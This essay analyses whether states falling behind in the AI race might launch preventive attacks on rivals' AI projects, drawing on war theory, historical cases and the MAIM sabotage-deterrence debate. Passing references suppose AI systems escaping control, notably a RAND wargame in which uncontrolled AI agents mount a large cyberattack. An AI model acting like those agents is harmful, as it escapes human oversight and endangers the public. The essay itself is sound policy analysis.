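# Preventive attack by states falling behind in AI: how to judge the risk and reduce it

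## Why a closing window can lead a declining state to attack

A preventive attack is an attack on a rival that is not about to strike, made to stop it from becoming stronger later. The idea has entered the debate over artificial intelligence (AI) because a big enough lead in AI might give one state, the leader, military power that others could no longer resist. A state that is behind, a laggard, may then prefer to sabotage or bomb the leader's AI projects while it still can. Some strategists hope the threat of sabotage will deter any state from bidding for AI dominance, a scheme called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). The reasoning behind preventive attack is far older than AI, and the evidence for it comes from past wars between great powers and from a few cases in which war did not break out.

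A preventive attack seems strange because nobody is forcing the attacker into war, and even the winner of a war suffers losses. *Rationalist explanations for war* (Fearon, 1995) extends this puzzle to war in general. Fighting destroys things that both sides value, so beforehand there should nearly always be some settlement that both would prefer. An explanation of a war therefore has to show why the two sides could not reach that settlement, as well as why attacking looked worthwhile. For a preventive attack, it has to show what stops a rising state that does not want to be hit while it is still weak from offering enough, now and later, to make the attack pointless.

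A preventive attack differs from a pre-emptive attack, which a state makes because it believes that its rival is about to strike. Stephen Van Evera, in *Causes of War* (1999), adds that a pre-emptive attacker also expects an advantage from moving first. Both sides can have that incentive at once, whereas only the declining state has a preventive motive, since the rising state wants to avoid or delay war. The remedies also differ. Better early warning reduces the advantage of a surprise attack, but it does nothing for a state whose relative strength is declining over several years. A state can have both motives. Van Evera includes Israel's 1967 attack on Egypt among his examples of each, because Israeli leaders feared an imminent strike and also estimated that each day they waited, while Arab armies gathered, would mean about two hundred more Israeli casualties.

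### Van Evera's theory of windows

Van Evera, a political scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, uses "window" for a period when a state's relative strength is falling or about to fall. In a window of opportunity, the state can still attack with a good chance of success. A window of vulnerability is a period, open or approaching, when it is exposed to a stronger rival. One shift in power can open both if the state expects to drop from dominance to helplessness. Windows vary in length. Russia's military build-up, due to finish in 1917, gave German leaders in 1914 a window of about three years, while Germany's faster mobilisation that August gave them one of a few weeks. Windows can come from growth or rearmament inside a state, or from diplomacy, as when a state briefly has more allies than usual.

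Van Evera lists seven effects of a closing window. The most obvious is preventive war. In September 1941, Japan's naval chief of staff told his colleagues that "we are getting weaker" while the enemy was getting stronger. A milder effect is risky diplomacy, in which a government that would not choose war becomes more willing to risk it. In 1914, the German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, thought Germany's window was too small to justify starting a war with Russia, France and Britain, but large enough to justify risking one over Serbia.

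A rising state has the opposite interest, since it gains by keeping the peace until it has risen. One might expect the two pressures to cancel out. They don't, in Van Evera's account, because windows also damage the diplomacy that could keep the peace, and they do so in four ways:

- Promises lose value. Japanese leaders in 1941 doubted any deal with the United States because they expected Washington to break it once American strength had grown.
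- Everyone comes to expect war, which makes other dangers worse. Russia mobilised early in 1914 partly because its leaders knew that Germany was considering a preventive war against them.
- Rising states hide their grievances and aims so as not to provoke an attack. Hitler spoke of peace in 1933, while Germany was weak, and the lulled democracies rearmed late.
- Governments hurry. Stalin broke off talks with Finland in 1939 and attacked before the Finns had understood that refusal meant war.

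The seventh effect comes after the shift, when a state that has risen peacefully demands privileges to match its new power and the state that has declined often refuses to grant them.

A declining state does not always attack. It can look for allies or rearm instead, and states with few disputes have little reason to fear each other's growth. Sometimes a rising state puts off a confrontation for so long that the dispute fades. Van Evera thinks such benign cases are much less common than dangerous ones.

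He tested the theory by asking whether these effects appear when leaders see a large window and whether the leaders themselves give the window as their reason, rather than by counting wars. Japan in 1940–41 fits the theory best. Its planners estimated the ratio of their navy's strength to the American navy's at 7:10 in late 1941 and expected it to fall to 3:10 by 1944. After the American oil embargo of July 1941, Japan had at most two years of fuel. It then attacked a country with about ten times its industrial power, and its top policy group seems never to have seriously discussed whether Japan could win.

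Germany from 1933 to 1945 is a harder test of window theory because ideology could also explain its wars. Hitler's ideology made the Soviet Union the main target. Yet he attacked France and the Low Countries first, in 1940, arguing that Germany's military lead was shrinking and that the Soviet army was then too weak to interfere. Ideology explains the war against the Jews, and both theories predict the invasion of the Soviet Union, but window theory better explains the wars in the west.

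The United States between 1950 and 1954 is the most useful case for judging a future danger because no war came. It shows that a closing window can lead a state to risk war without starting one. American defence spending more than tripled, from $13.1 billion to $46.6 billion. Policy was cautious while officials thought the country weak, and became much tougher from 1952, once they thought it strong. In September 1953 President Eisenhower wondered whether duty to future generations required starting a war at the best moment. Van Evera counts the absence of that war as a failed prediction. He explains it by noting that American superiority was going to fade into parity, not inferiority, and that a war would have brought heavy losses and been unpopular with allies.

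Stam (2001), reviewing Van Evera's *Causes of War*, thought the book framed its hypotheses well but did less well in testing them on a small set of cases. The objection has some force. Van Evera picked Japan and Germany partly because the windows there were very large, or seemed so, and he did not test whether wars are more common where windows are larger, because collecting the data would have taken a massive effort. His three cases are good evidence that windows shape how leaders reason, but they provide little evidence of how often a window ends in war.

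Van Evera's most important finding is that windows are "common in perception, rare in reality", as he put it in his lecture notes, *Military Power and the Causes of War* (2018). Preventive war has sometimes worked, as it did for Japan against Russia in 1904, but more often it has ruined the attacker. In hindsight, Germany had no real window in 1914. Japan's window in 1941 was large, but not large enough to make the war winnable. Bismarck called preventive war "suicide for fear of death". Van Evera does not settle why leaders imagine windows so readily.

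The size of a real window depends on how sharply relative power shifts and how easy conquest is. Arms races, uneven economic growth and changing alliances make the shifts sharper, as does secrecy, because a state that cannot see a rival's build-up responds to it late. Suppose the ratio of forces between two states flips from 1:2 to 2:1. If an attacker can win with less than a 2:1 advantage, the window is huge. If it needs 3:1, neither state can conquer the other before or after the flip, so there is no window. Steadier balances of power, more openness, stronger defences and less expectation of a later war would therefore reduce the danger. Van Evera expects the largest gains from correcting false beliefs about windows.

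### Why the leader cannot buy peace

A closing window explains why the laggard is tempted to attack, but not why the leader fails to offer it a deal it would prefer to war. Fearon finds two good answers to the general puzzle of why states fight instead of making a deal. The first is that states hide their real strength and resolve, and have reasons to bluff about them, so they can misjudge what the other side would accept. The second, which applies to preventive war, is that a rising state cannot bind itself not to use its future strength, so others have little reason to trust its promises today. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on superintelligence (AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks), applies both answers to a race for superintelligence and also gives more weight to the second.

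Suppose two states dispute something worth 1 today and 9 over the rest of the future, for a total of 10. If they go to war, each side loses 1, and the winner takes everything from then on. The laggard has a 0.5 probability of winning if it fights today, but only 0.1 if it waits until the leader has pulled ahead.

Fighting today is worth 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4 to the laggard, and the same to the leader. War therefore leaves the two of them with 8 out of 10, and an even split, 5 each, would suit both better. The trouble lies in delivering it. The leader can hand over all of today's value, which is 1. To beat war, the laggard then needs more than 3 of the future 9. But once the leader is strong it can get 0.9 × 9 − 1 = 7.1 by fighting, so it will never settle for less than 7.1, whatever it promised earlier. That leaves 1.9 for the laggard: the 0.9 that a later war would win it on average, before costs,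 plus the 1 that the leader would concede to avoid such a war. Waiting is worth at most

1 + 0.9 + 1 = 2.9.

Since 4 is more than 2.9, the laggard fights, even though both sides know of a split that would leave them better off.

Small changes in these numbers would lead the laggard to wait. It would wait if its later chance of winning were above about 0.22, because waiting would then be worth more than 4. It would also wait if its losses from war today were 3 instead of 1, because fighting would then be worth only 5 − 3 = 2.

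Under the general rule in Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), bargaining breaks down when the amount the rising side could secure by fighting grows from one period to the next by more than peace saves. In the example, the leader could secure 4 now and 7.1 later, a gain of 3.1, while peace saves only 2. The speed of the shift therefore matters as well as its size. If the same decline came in many small steps, the leader would have a chance to compensate the laggard at each one.

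A declining state may attack even if neither side misreads the other and the rising state has no plan to invade. It attacks, Fearon writes, because it "fears the peace it will have to accept". Before 1914, Russia might sincerely have wished to promise Austria-Hungary restraint in the Balkans. But once stronger, it would have had every reason to press harder there, and Austria-Hungary could not have stopped it, so the promise was hardly worth making. One way to avoid war is for the rising state to give up part of what makes it stronger, as European powers sometimes did when they let rivals take territory to match their own gains. Fearon doubts that preventive logic alone caused the First World War, but thinks it made Berlin more willing to risk war.

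*Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, published by Political Violence at a Glance, discusses work by the political scientists Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro. They argue that shifts in power big and fast enough to threaten war mostly come from deliberate arms programmes, and that a rival that can see such a programme clearly can often deter it by threatening to attack. The risk of war is greater when the programme is hard to see.

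### Two attacks that did not happen

Nuclear weapons seemed likely to cause the kind of sudden shift that the theory describes. After 1945, while only the United States had the bomb, the British philosopher Bertrand Russell argued that Washington should press the Soviet Union to accept international control of atomic weapons and threaten war if it refused. He preferred a war before Moscow had the bomb to a far worse one afterwards.

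No government adopted the idea. The American stockpile was small, and the Soviet army could have answered an atomic attack by overrunning much of Western Europe. NSC-68, the secret study that spurred the American build-up of 1950, considered preventive war and rejected it because atomic strikes would probably not have made Moscow surrender and many Americans would have found a surprise attack repugnant. By then the window Russell had in mind had already closed, because the Soviet Union had tested its first bomb in August 1949, several years earlier than American intelligence had thought most likely.

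The United States came closer to a preventive attack in the case of China. One adviser recalled that President Kennedy expected a Chinese nuclear test to be perhaps the worst event of the 1960s. Declassified papers in Burr and Richelson's *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (2000) show that his officials drew up contingency plans for air attacks on the nuclear sites and looked into a raid by commandos from Taiwan. The National Security Archive's *The Possibility of an Accidental Drop on Chinese Nuclear Facilities* (2014) reports that the head of the Atomic Energy Commission recorded in his diary a White House discussion of an "accidental drop" on the Chinese facilities, a passage missing from the official published record. In early 1964 the national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, wrote "I'm for this" on a memo about a possible strike, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S.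 Considered ’64 Bombing to Keep China Nuclear-Free*.

Washington held back partly because the Soviets, whom it wanted as partners, refused, and partly because it could not be sure that an attack would work. *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964* (Burr and Richelson, 2001) summarises two documents that raised such doubts. A Joint Chiefs of Staff study of April 1963 found no guarantee that force would bring China into a test ban, and a State Department paper of June 1964 warned that strikes might miss part of the programme and that China could rebuild the rest. The doubts about targets were sound, because American analysts expected a plutonium bomb and the Chinese built one from enriched uranium. A raid on the suspected plutonium works might therefore have left the real source of bomb fuel standing.

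The State Department also came to doubt that there was much of a window. Robert Johnson, the official who studied the question most closely, concluded that a Chinese bomb would not change the balance of power in East Asia, and that the United States would remain far stronger even if China had intercontinental missiles (quoted in The Diplomat's *How a State Department Study Prevented Nuclear War With China*, 2017). According to the National Security Archive, a department study from October 1963 found that the bomb's direct military value to China lay in deterring attacks on Chinese territory. In the terms of the invented example, Johnson was telling his superiors that America's later chances would stay high and that attacking now would do the United States more harm than they supposed.

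One study isn't enough to establish this section's title, because politics also mattered. President Lyndon Johnson faced an election in November 1964, and on 15 September his advisers opposed any unprovoked American attack on China's nuclear sites without the Soviets. China tested its bomb on 16 October. Officials discussed force for some months afterwards, but Burr and Richelson found that top officials would now consider it only if China first committed major aggression against its neighbours.

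## When an AI lead creates pressure for preventive attack

Robert Johnson judged the Chinese bomb by how much it would change the balance of power. An AI lead should be judged the same way, and Burdette and Demelash (2025), two researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, offer a method in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They use the theory of preventive war to ask whether the approach of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks, could tempt states into war, either to secure its advantages or to deny them to a rival. They don't try to settle whether AGI is near.

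Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, quotes the test's four variables in his newsletter, *Import AI 430* (2025): the shift in power that a state expects, how well an attack would work, what the state would lose by attacking, and whether conflict with the rival seems inevitable.

### What an attacker has to believe

Pressure to attack is greatest when a lagging state's leaders expect AGI to bring explosive economic growth and a decisive military advantage, especially if they also think the change will come fast and the first state to build AGI will keep its lead. If AI spreads slowly through economies and armed forces, the lagging state has more time to catch up and less reason to fear permanent inferiority. Under Powell's rule, a slower shift in power is also easier to bargain over.

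A state that fears decline has a reason to attack only if the attack could work. An attack would probably only delay the rival, so the attacker has to judge whether the delay would be long enough to matter. That depends on how developers build AGI. If they need enormous data centres, a project may rely on a few sites that a rival can find and damage. If a better training method on ordinary hardware is enough, there may be no target worth hitting. Because a trained model is a file, its owner can also keep copies elsewhere.

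Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), who proposed MAIM, assume that sabotage would be relatively easy. States already treat data centres as targets. In March 2026 Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during its conflict with the United States. But damaging a building is much easier than setting back a national AI project by years. In 1964 the State Department had the same doubt about bombing China's nuclear sites.

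The harm an attacker would suffer depends mostly on how the rival responds. Jacob Stokes, a former national security official in the Obama administration, thinks cyberattacks on AGI systems "might not provoke large-scale retaliation" (quoted in Wilkins, *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, 2026). Bombing data centres in a nuclear-armed country, by contrast, could start a general war. Karl Mueller, in an essay for *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), adds that cyberattacks, sabotage and assassinations could stay hidden, unlike a large air strike, and that a state cannot credibly threaten to punish an attacker it cannot identify. Such attacks may also achieve less, since a company that loses one training run to sabotage still has its chips and staff.

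The last variable covers both war and what the RAND study calls "excessive coercive demands" from a rival that has become stronger. A state that expects one or the other whatever it does will compare attacking now with fighting or giving in later from a worse position, rather than with peace. The commitment problem strengthens this expectation because the leading state's promises of restraint have little credibility. Relations between the United States and China are not that bad at present. Their leaders discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks, according to Stokes's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), written for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank.

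The RAND study concludes that leaders "might roll the iron dice" if they believed both that AGI was about to leave them at the mercy of enemies committed to their destruction and that force could prevent this without escalating to a general war that might destroy them anyway. These beliefs are hard to combine because a rival that thinks AGI will decide everything will fight hard to keep its project. An attack big enough to stop the project is therefore also likely to start a general war.

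### Why the leader may be the attacker

Burdette and Demelash worked through three scenarios of how preventive pressure could lead to war. They concluded that the probability of war is low in absolute terms, but that a preventive attack is more likely as an attempt to preserve a monopoly on AGI than as an attempt to prevent one. Both conclusions are judgements based on theory and scenarios, since there are no past AGI races to study.

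In Van Evera's theory, the state with a motive for preventive attack is the one whose relative position is about to get worse. That can be the leading state, although the debate about AI and preventive attack is mostly about laggards. If only one state has AGI and a rival comes close to building its own, the leader is about to lose a very valuable monopoly.

The numbers from the earlier invented dispute show how this works. The dispute is worth 1 today and 9 over the future, and war costs each side 1. This time the leader alone has AGI and would win a war today with probability 0.9. Once the rival has AGI too, that falls to 0.5. Attacking now is worth 0.9 × 10 − 1 = 8 to the leader. If it waits, it can get at most the whole of today's 1. Afterwards the rival will not settle for less than 0.5 × 9 − 1 = 3.5, which leaves 5.5 for the leader. Waiting is therefore worth at most

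1 + 5.5 = 6.5.

So the leader attacks, although waiting would only have brought it down to equality.

The monopolist is the more likely attacker, probably because it knows more and can do more. This doesn't follow from the arithmetic alone, since a laggard could have just as strong a motive with different numbers. But a laggard that wants to prevent a monopoly has to act before AGI exists, so it has to guess what AGI will do and when it will arrive. A monopolist has seen what its own system can do, and may be able to use it to find targets, disrupt defences and limit retaliation, which would make an attack more effective and less damaging to the monopolist.

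History supports this ranking less than the logic does. The United States had a monopoly on nuclear weapons for four years and did not attack the Soviet Union to keep it. Van Evera explains American restraint in the early 1950s partly by the fact that American superiority was going to fade into parity, which a state losing an AGI monopoly would also face. In the example, the leader would hold back if its own losses from war today were above 2.5 instead of 1, and losses against a rival with nuclear weapons could be far larger. An AGI monopolist would have a stronger motive to attack than Eisenhower had only if it expected parity to be much more dangerous, or expected its own AI to protect it from the rival's response.

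CNAS divides the competition into four phases: both states are pursuing AGI, one is about to reach it, only one has it, and both have it. A laggard's window would fall mainly when its rival is about to reach AGI, and a leader's when it alone has AGI. The phases may be hard to tell apart if nobody can observe AGI arriving. A leader might then not realise that it had a monopoly, and a laggard might strike after its rival already had AGI.

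A country that leads in AI can also plan for falling behind. The United States is ahead, but Stokes considers what it could do as the "laggard state" if China reached AGI first, including physical infiltration and cyberattack. The report recommends an exercise to test when and how Washington might intervene to stop China from developing AGI, and Stokes wants the government to consider military strikes as an option. This is one think tank's advice, not evidence of a plan, but Chinese officials can read it, and it gives them reason to wonder what the United States would do if its lead shrank.

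### What a lead of a few months is worth

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates that American frontier models are months ahead of China's, which by itself is a small gap. Reaching a given capability a week early would not decide the competition. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* argues that the size of the gap in capabilities is what matters, and that China is unlikely to lose its great-power status if its AI always stays nearly as good as America's.

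To judge the gap in capabilities from a lead measured in months, one also needs to know how fast AI is improving. Suppose the leader is six months ahead when it reaches intelligence recursion, fully autonomous AI research in which AI systems design their successors. The laggard, still progressing at the old pace, needs six months to reach the same point. If recursion makes the leader's progress ten times faster, in that time the leader makes progress that would once have taken five years. If recursion makes progress only one and a half times faster, the leader makes nine months' worth. Only the first case looks like the sudden shift in power that is dangerous according to preventive theory.

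Most people who expect a decisive lead have something like the first case in mind. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* estimates a more than 50% chance that a state would gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead too large for rivals to resist, if it alone had superintelligence. The state might outgrow the rest of the world economically, invent new weapons, or undermine its rivals' ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* argues that the first state to reach AGI would keep its monopoly almost indefinitely, so no stalemate like the nuclear one could form. It mainly warns that a state would rush out an unsafe system to get there first. The same fear of losing the race could also lead a state to attack its rival's project.

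Whether such a lead would last depends partly on how easily others can copy it. Kritik Bakış's *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* contrasts a world in which catching up is easy with one in which it is hard. A laggard can steal a trained model's internal parameters, find better ways to train on older chips, or train a weaker system to imitate a stronger one. If these methods keep working, the leader's advantage will be short and the laggard will have less reason to attack. But the leader may become more likely to attack because it sees its monopoly ending sooner, at least if it has had the monopoly long enough to value it.

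A state also needs more than a better model to turn an AI lead into power. CNAS expects AGI to help a state only if it can do valuable tasks at a reasonable cost, and thinks states could sometimes fail to turn it into power. An expert quoted in The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* thinks a three-month gap could disappear quickly if the other side were better at using AI in military operations. Burdette (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, recommends that the American military use AI to support large numbers of forces, deception, resilience against cyberattack, and mission command, which leaves subordinates to decide how to carry out their orders. Armed forces would have to reorganise and train to benefit from much of this. The argument from slow adoption is weaker against a superintelligence, which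 might also speed up adoption. Even so, factories and weapons take time to build, and the lagging state can observe some of that work.

Nuclear weapons are the strongest reason to doubt that an AI lead would leave a great power defenceless. Fearon's essay in the collection by Kreps and colleagues argues that AGI will not produce a reliable disarming strike against a well-prepared nuclear state or a perfect defence against its missiles. Both would be enormously complex, and no state could test them under real conditions. The defender could use decoys, move its forces unpredictably, disconnect vital systems from outside networks or find other ways to deliver its weapons. Even a state with a huge lead in wealth and conventional forces could not safely invade the defender.

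If Fearon is right, nuclear weapons reduce the pressure for preventive attack. They make the expected shift smaller, because the laggard would keep the means to deter an invasion. They also make an attack more dangerous, because the leader has them too. But Fearon does not show that an AI lead would be harmless. A state that is safe from invasion might still face economic pressure, political subversion or the loss of its influence abroad. A government might take risks to avoid these losses, though it is harder to see why it would accept nuclear war over them.

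The case for a decisive lead therefore depends on two uncertain steps: a large speed-up in AI research and a way to overcome nuclear deterrence. Fearon's objections to the second step seem stronger than any argument yet made for it. A lead of a few months could become very valuable even if it didn't allow the leader to disarm any rival.

### China and Russia as laggards

China has a good reason to wait. If its companies stay within months of the American ones, its chances in a later confrontation need not fall far. In the previous section's invented example, the laggard waited if it expected more than about a 0.22 chance of winning later. A state with a strong economy, a nuclear arsenal and a competitive AI industry could easily hope for better than that. Attacking American data centres would also expose China's own to retaliation.

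Beijing also does not seem to see AGI as the only thing that matters. CNAS finds that AGI is rising among the government's priorities but is not the guiding aim of China's AI community, as it is in Silicon Valley. IAPS treats the claim that China would expect American superintelligence to bring down the Communist Party or end China's status as a great power as a premise that needs argument. The argument from catching up could weaken quickly, though, if China's leaders saw the gap widening and concluded they could not close it.

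Russia is already closer to that position. It has no AI company that competes with the American and Chinese leaders, and it has less to lose if AI data centres become accepted targets, so it lacks two of China's reasons for restraint. But Russia relies on nuclear weapons for its security against the United States, so an American lead would make it defenceless only if AI could neutralise those weapons. Russian leaders who accepted Fearon's argument could tolerate being far behind. If they came to believe that an American system was about to find Russia's submarines and mobile missiles, they would expect a period of vulnerability and have no AI programme of their own that could end it.

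An attack would also help Russia less than China. Stopping the American projects could leave China in the lead, and Russia might fear Chinese dominance too. To prevent anyone from gaining a monopoly, Russia would have to keep holding back both countries. Russia has the least hope of catching up, so it may have the strongest motive to attack, but it may also have some of the worst options.

### How beliefs about AGI change the danger

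Leaders will act on what they think AGI can do, whether or not they are right. Mueller's central point is that a state could attack because it fears its rival will soon be capable of a disarming strike, even if such a strike is technically infeasible. Van Evera found the same pattern in older wars, whose leaders often saw windows of opportunity or vulnerability that did not exist. Even a sound argument that nuclear deterrence will survive AGI will do little to prevent an attack if leaders don't believe it.

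The case for racing to superintelligence adds to the pressure for preventive attack. It assumes that the first state to build superintelligence will gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this. Rival governments that understand it have a reason to attack before the leader builds superintelligence. If they don't understand it, they have less reason to race, so the leader has less need to hurry. A defender of racing can fairly reply that a rival may believe in superintelligence and still judge an attack hopeless. But the case for racing then depends on how the rival weighs its likely losses from an attack, which the leader can easily misread.

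Clark sees a dilemma for government advisers, because telling leaders how powerful AI may become could help them prepare but could also make them more willing to attack. Uncertainty does not reliably prevent an attack either. RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* argues that not knowing what AGI will do could make preventive pressure especially strong, but could also discourage leaders from taking great risks over a danger whose size and timing are unclear.

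Two essays in the collection by Kreps and colleagues disagree about whether a faster AI race would help. Sarah Kreps thinks the greatest danger lies in a long, ambiguous period before AGI in which states misjudge each other, so a faster and more open race could be safer. Miles Brundage replies, in effect, that racing makes companies and states cut corners on safety and security. Preventive theory partly supports both views. Openness helps a state judge a rival's programme, but a rapid shift in power leaves less time to make a deal. Kreps's argument depends on the race being open as well as fast, but competition gives both sides reasons to hide what they have.

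RAND has tested how people reason about such choices in its Day After AGI exercises, in which ten to sixteen participants spend two hours advising the American president in an imagined crisis. Some groups play members of the National Security Council, with a facilitator as the National Security Advisor, while others draw on their own experience. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a scenario called Two Moonshots. Participants first learned that China had decided on a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within twelve months. Then a leading American company said it had crossed a performance threshold that amounted to AGI and asked for government support.

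Participants who thought AGI would give a first-mover advantage favoured a more aggressive response that would bypass the government's usual procedures. Participants' views of that advantage also affected how seriously they considered measures that might help American AI but make a crisis with China more dangerous. Those more worried about falling behind than about threats to humanity wanted to speed up American progress or counter China's, while those more worried about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with Beijing. Root (2026) gets a similar result from game theory in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, where adding shared dangers such as misuse and loss of control to a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation.

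The exercises support the RAND study's claim that beliefs about AGI matter, but they cannot show how often such beliefs would lead to an attack. The participants were advising an American president in a game, and nobody's country was at risk. Chinese or Russian leaders might weigh the same facts differently.

A second scenario, Robot Insurgency, shows how misidentifying an attacker could matter as much as misjudging the technology. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of the scenario, in which participants faced a massive cyberattack that the government could not trace. They favoured very different and incompatible responses depending on whether they suspected China, terrorists or a rogue AI. About a week later in game time, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents had caused the attack. In a real crisis, a government that guessed wrong could retaliate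 against an innocent state when both already feared an attack.

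## Whether threatened sabotage would stop the leader or start a war

*Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025, argues that the laggard's temptation to attack could help keep the peace. It proposes MAIM, deterrence by the threat of sabotage. The paper is by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google; and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI.

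### The MAIM argument

The argument starts from the claim that a rival's superintelligence threatens a state whether or not the rival can control it. A rival that keeps control could gain a decisive strategic advantage, and if it loses control, the AI could endanger everyone, including the rival's own allies. Promises of good behaviour address only the first danger, and the commitment problem makes them weak even there. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), replying to MAIM's critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, think American assurances would not reassure Russia.

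An intelligence recursion is the most likely way for a lead of a few months to become overwhelming. It is also a likely way to lose control, because people would supervise very little of the work. Rivals therefore have the most reason to act when a recursion begins. They also have the means, because frontier AI depends on huge, expensive data centres and most AI companies have weak security. Protecting the data centres and companies would take years and slow the project.

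A state falling behind could start with espionage, then escalate to covert sabotage, open cyberattacks, physical strikes on data centres and finally wider hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. Starting with the milder responses gives the leader a chance to stop before the damage gets worse. Hendrycks and Khoja call such sabotage pre-emption, but in Van Evera's terms it is preventive, because the leader is not about to strike anyone.

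*Superintelligence Strategy* calls MAIM the default because it can exist without a formal agreement. Intelligence agencies already spy on rival technology, and military cyber units already prepare to disrupt it. If the argument is right, MAIM already applies to the AI powers.

Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, separates a prediction from a recommendation that often comes with it. The prediction is that Chinese threats or attacks will stop the United States from building superintelligence alone. The recommendation is that both countries should keep their projects open to sabotage and advance slowly together, because this is the safest route available. One can accept either without the other. For example, someone who expects sabotage may want to prevent it because they think it will end in nuclear war. Delaney thinks whether the recommendation is right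 depends on how bad a nuclear war would be, how likely researchers are to make superintelligence safe without the extra time, and how much one minds sharing the future with China.

### Whether rivals could see the danger in time

States cannot enforce MAIM unless they can tell which projects are dangerous. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold doubts that they can. Spies can count chips and data centres, but these reveal little about better algorithms or training methods. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with a model that needed much less money and infrastructure than American ones. Research is also spread over many companies and sites, and it may advance in bursts. A spy who sees enough to judge a project can probably also steal from it, so monitoring could itself raise tensions.

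Arnold describes two mistakes Washington could make. It might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, take this for a bid for superintelligence, and sabotage a harmless project. Or it might overlook a new model design and respond too late. The second mistake looks so dangerous that each side could decide to strike on weak evidence. Each also knows that the other is reasoning this way, which gives it a pre-emptive motive to strike as well as a preventive one.

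Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility raises the odds of conflict. But they reply that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM, and that MAIM would at least push states towards inspections. Their first reply is fair, since a government that had never heard of MAIM could make the same mistakes.

The second point is weaker because it is circular, as David Abecassis points out in *Refining MAIM* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2025). States would use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections, but they would need the inspections to know when to carry out the threat. They could avoid this problem by threatening things unrelated to dangerous AI, though Abecassis expects states to resist that as blackmail.

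Abecassis also doubts that there is a usable red line. Hendrycks has suggested drawing it at thousands of AIs doing AI research without people, but Abecassis thinks it may be too late to respond by then, because recursive self-improvement could move faster than rivals can detect it. The leader could also approach the line in steps so small that none would justify an attack. An earlier line has other problems, because a model that gets better at programming usually gets better at AI research too, and developers can extend a model's abilities after training in ways they did not foresee.

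Hendrycks and Khoja answer that in most projections, a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which leaves time to intervene. They add that deterrence can work without precise red lines. No one has taken down the American power grid with a cyberattack, although Washington has never said exactly which attacks would bring which response.

The automation of AI research may have no moment that everybody notices, as they would a blackout, so the power grid is a poor comparison. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, think the early stages of this automation have arguably begun, because AI engineering now relies so heavily on coding agents. A vague line might still make the leader cautious, but it is much less useful to the laggard in judging when it can safely hold back, and preventing a war depends on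 that too.

### Whether the leader would give in

Even if the leader believes a threat of sabotage, it may not stop. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, point out that a leader loses about as much by halting its AI programme as by having a rival wreck it. The leader might as well keep going and hope the sabotage fails.

The threat of sabotage will stop the leader only if being sabotaged would leave it worse off than stopping voluntarily. Suppose, using invented numbers, that winning the race is worth 10 to the leader and losing its programme is worth 0, whether it stops voluntarily or is sabotaged. If sabotage would succeed with probability 0.8, racing is still worth 0.2 × 10 = 2, so the leader races. If successful sabotage also brings a further loss, L, racing is worth 2 − 0.8L, and the leader stops only if L is more than 2.5.

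That further loss would have to come from attacks on more than the AI project, or from the risk of war. Abecassis reaches the same conclusion, arguing that sabotage would probably only delay the project and that delay is a weak threat against a state that expects to dominate the world, so MAIM would have to rely on wider and more dangerous punishment. But the laggard could also make stopping more attractive. In the example, a deal worth more than 2 to the leader would be enough without further punishment. Delaney thinks that if China were worried enough to sabotage American AI, it would probably also accept limits on its own AI.

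Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even if the leader doesn't stop. If rivals threaten the riskiest methods, such as recursion, the leader may choose safer ones. If it protects itself instead, it diverts resources from research. And a leader that ignores repeated warnings has shown its intentions, so its rivals could justifiably consider "sober next steps". This is a reasonable case for a threat that slows the leader down. But rivals would consider those next steps only after the threat had failed, and they are the steps most likely to start a war.

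Another objection is that MAIM lacks the conditions that support mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear stand-off it is named after. The victim of a nuclear attack can see the missiles coming, knows who fired them and still has weapons to retaliate with. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, argue that none of this is assured in a contest over AI. The victim of a cyberattack may not know who carried it out, and nobody knows how well retaliation would work. They also argue that the leader could deter the saboteur. The American nuclear posture review of 2018 suggested that the United States might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons, so China might choose to risk American dominance rather than nuclear war.

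In reply, Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM does not depend on retaliation, because the sabotage comes before the leader has attacked anyone. They compare the sabotage to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. MAIM also does not depend on attribution, since a state can fear losing its project without knowing who would destroy it.

This answers the objection about MAD, but not the one about a leader that threatens to retaliate. It is also hard to reconcile with their claim that early sabotage can serve as a warning that the leader has crossed a line. If the leader doesn't know who carried out the sabotage, it doesn't know whose demands to meet, and it may retaliate against the wrong country.

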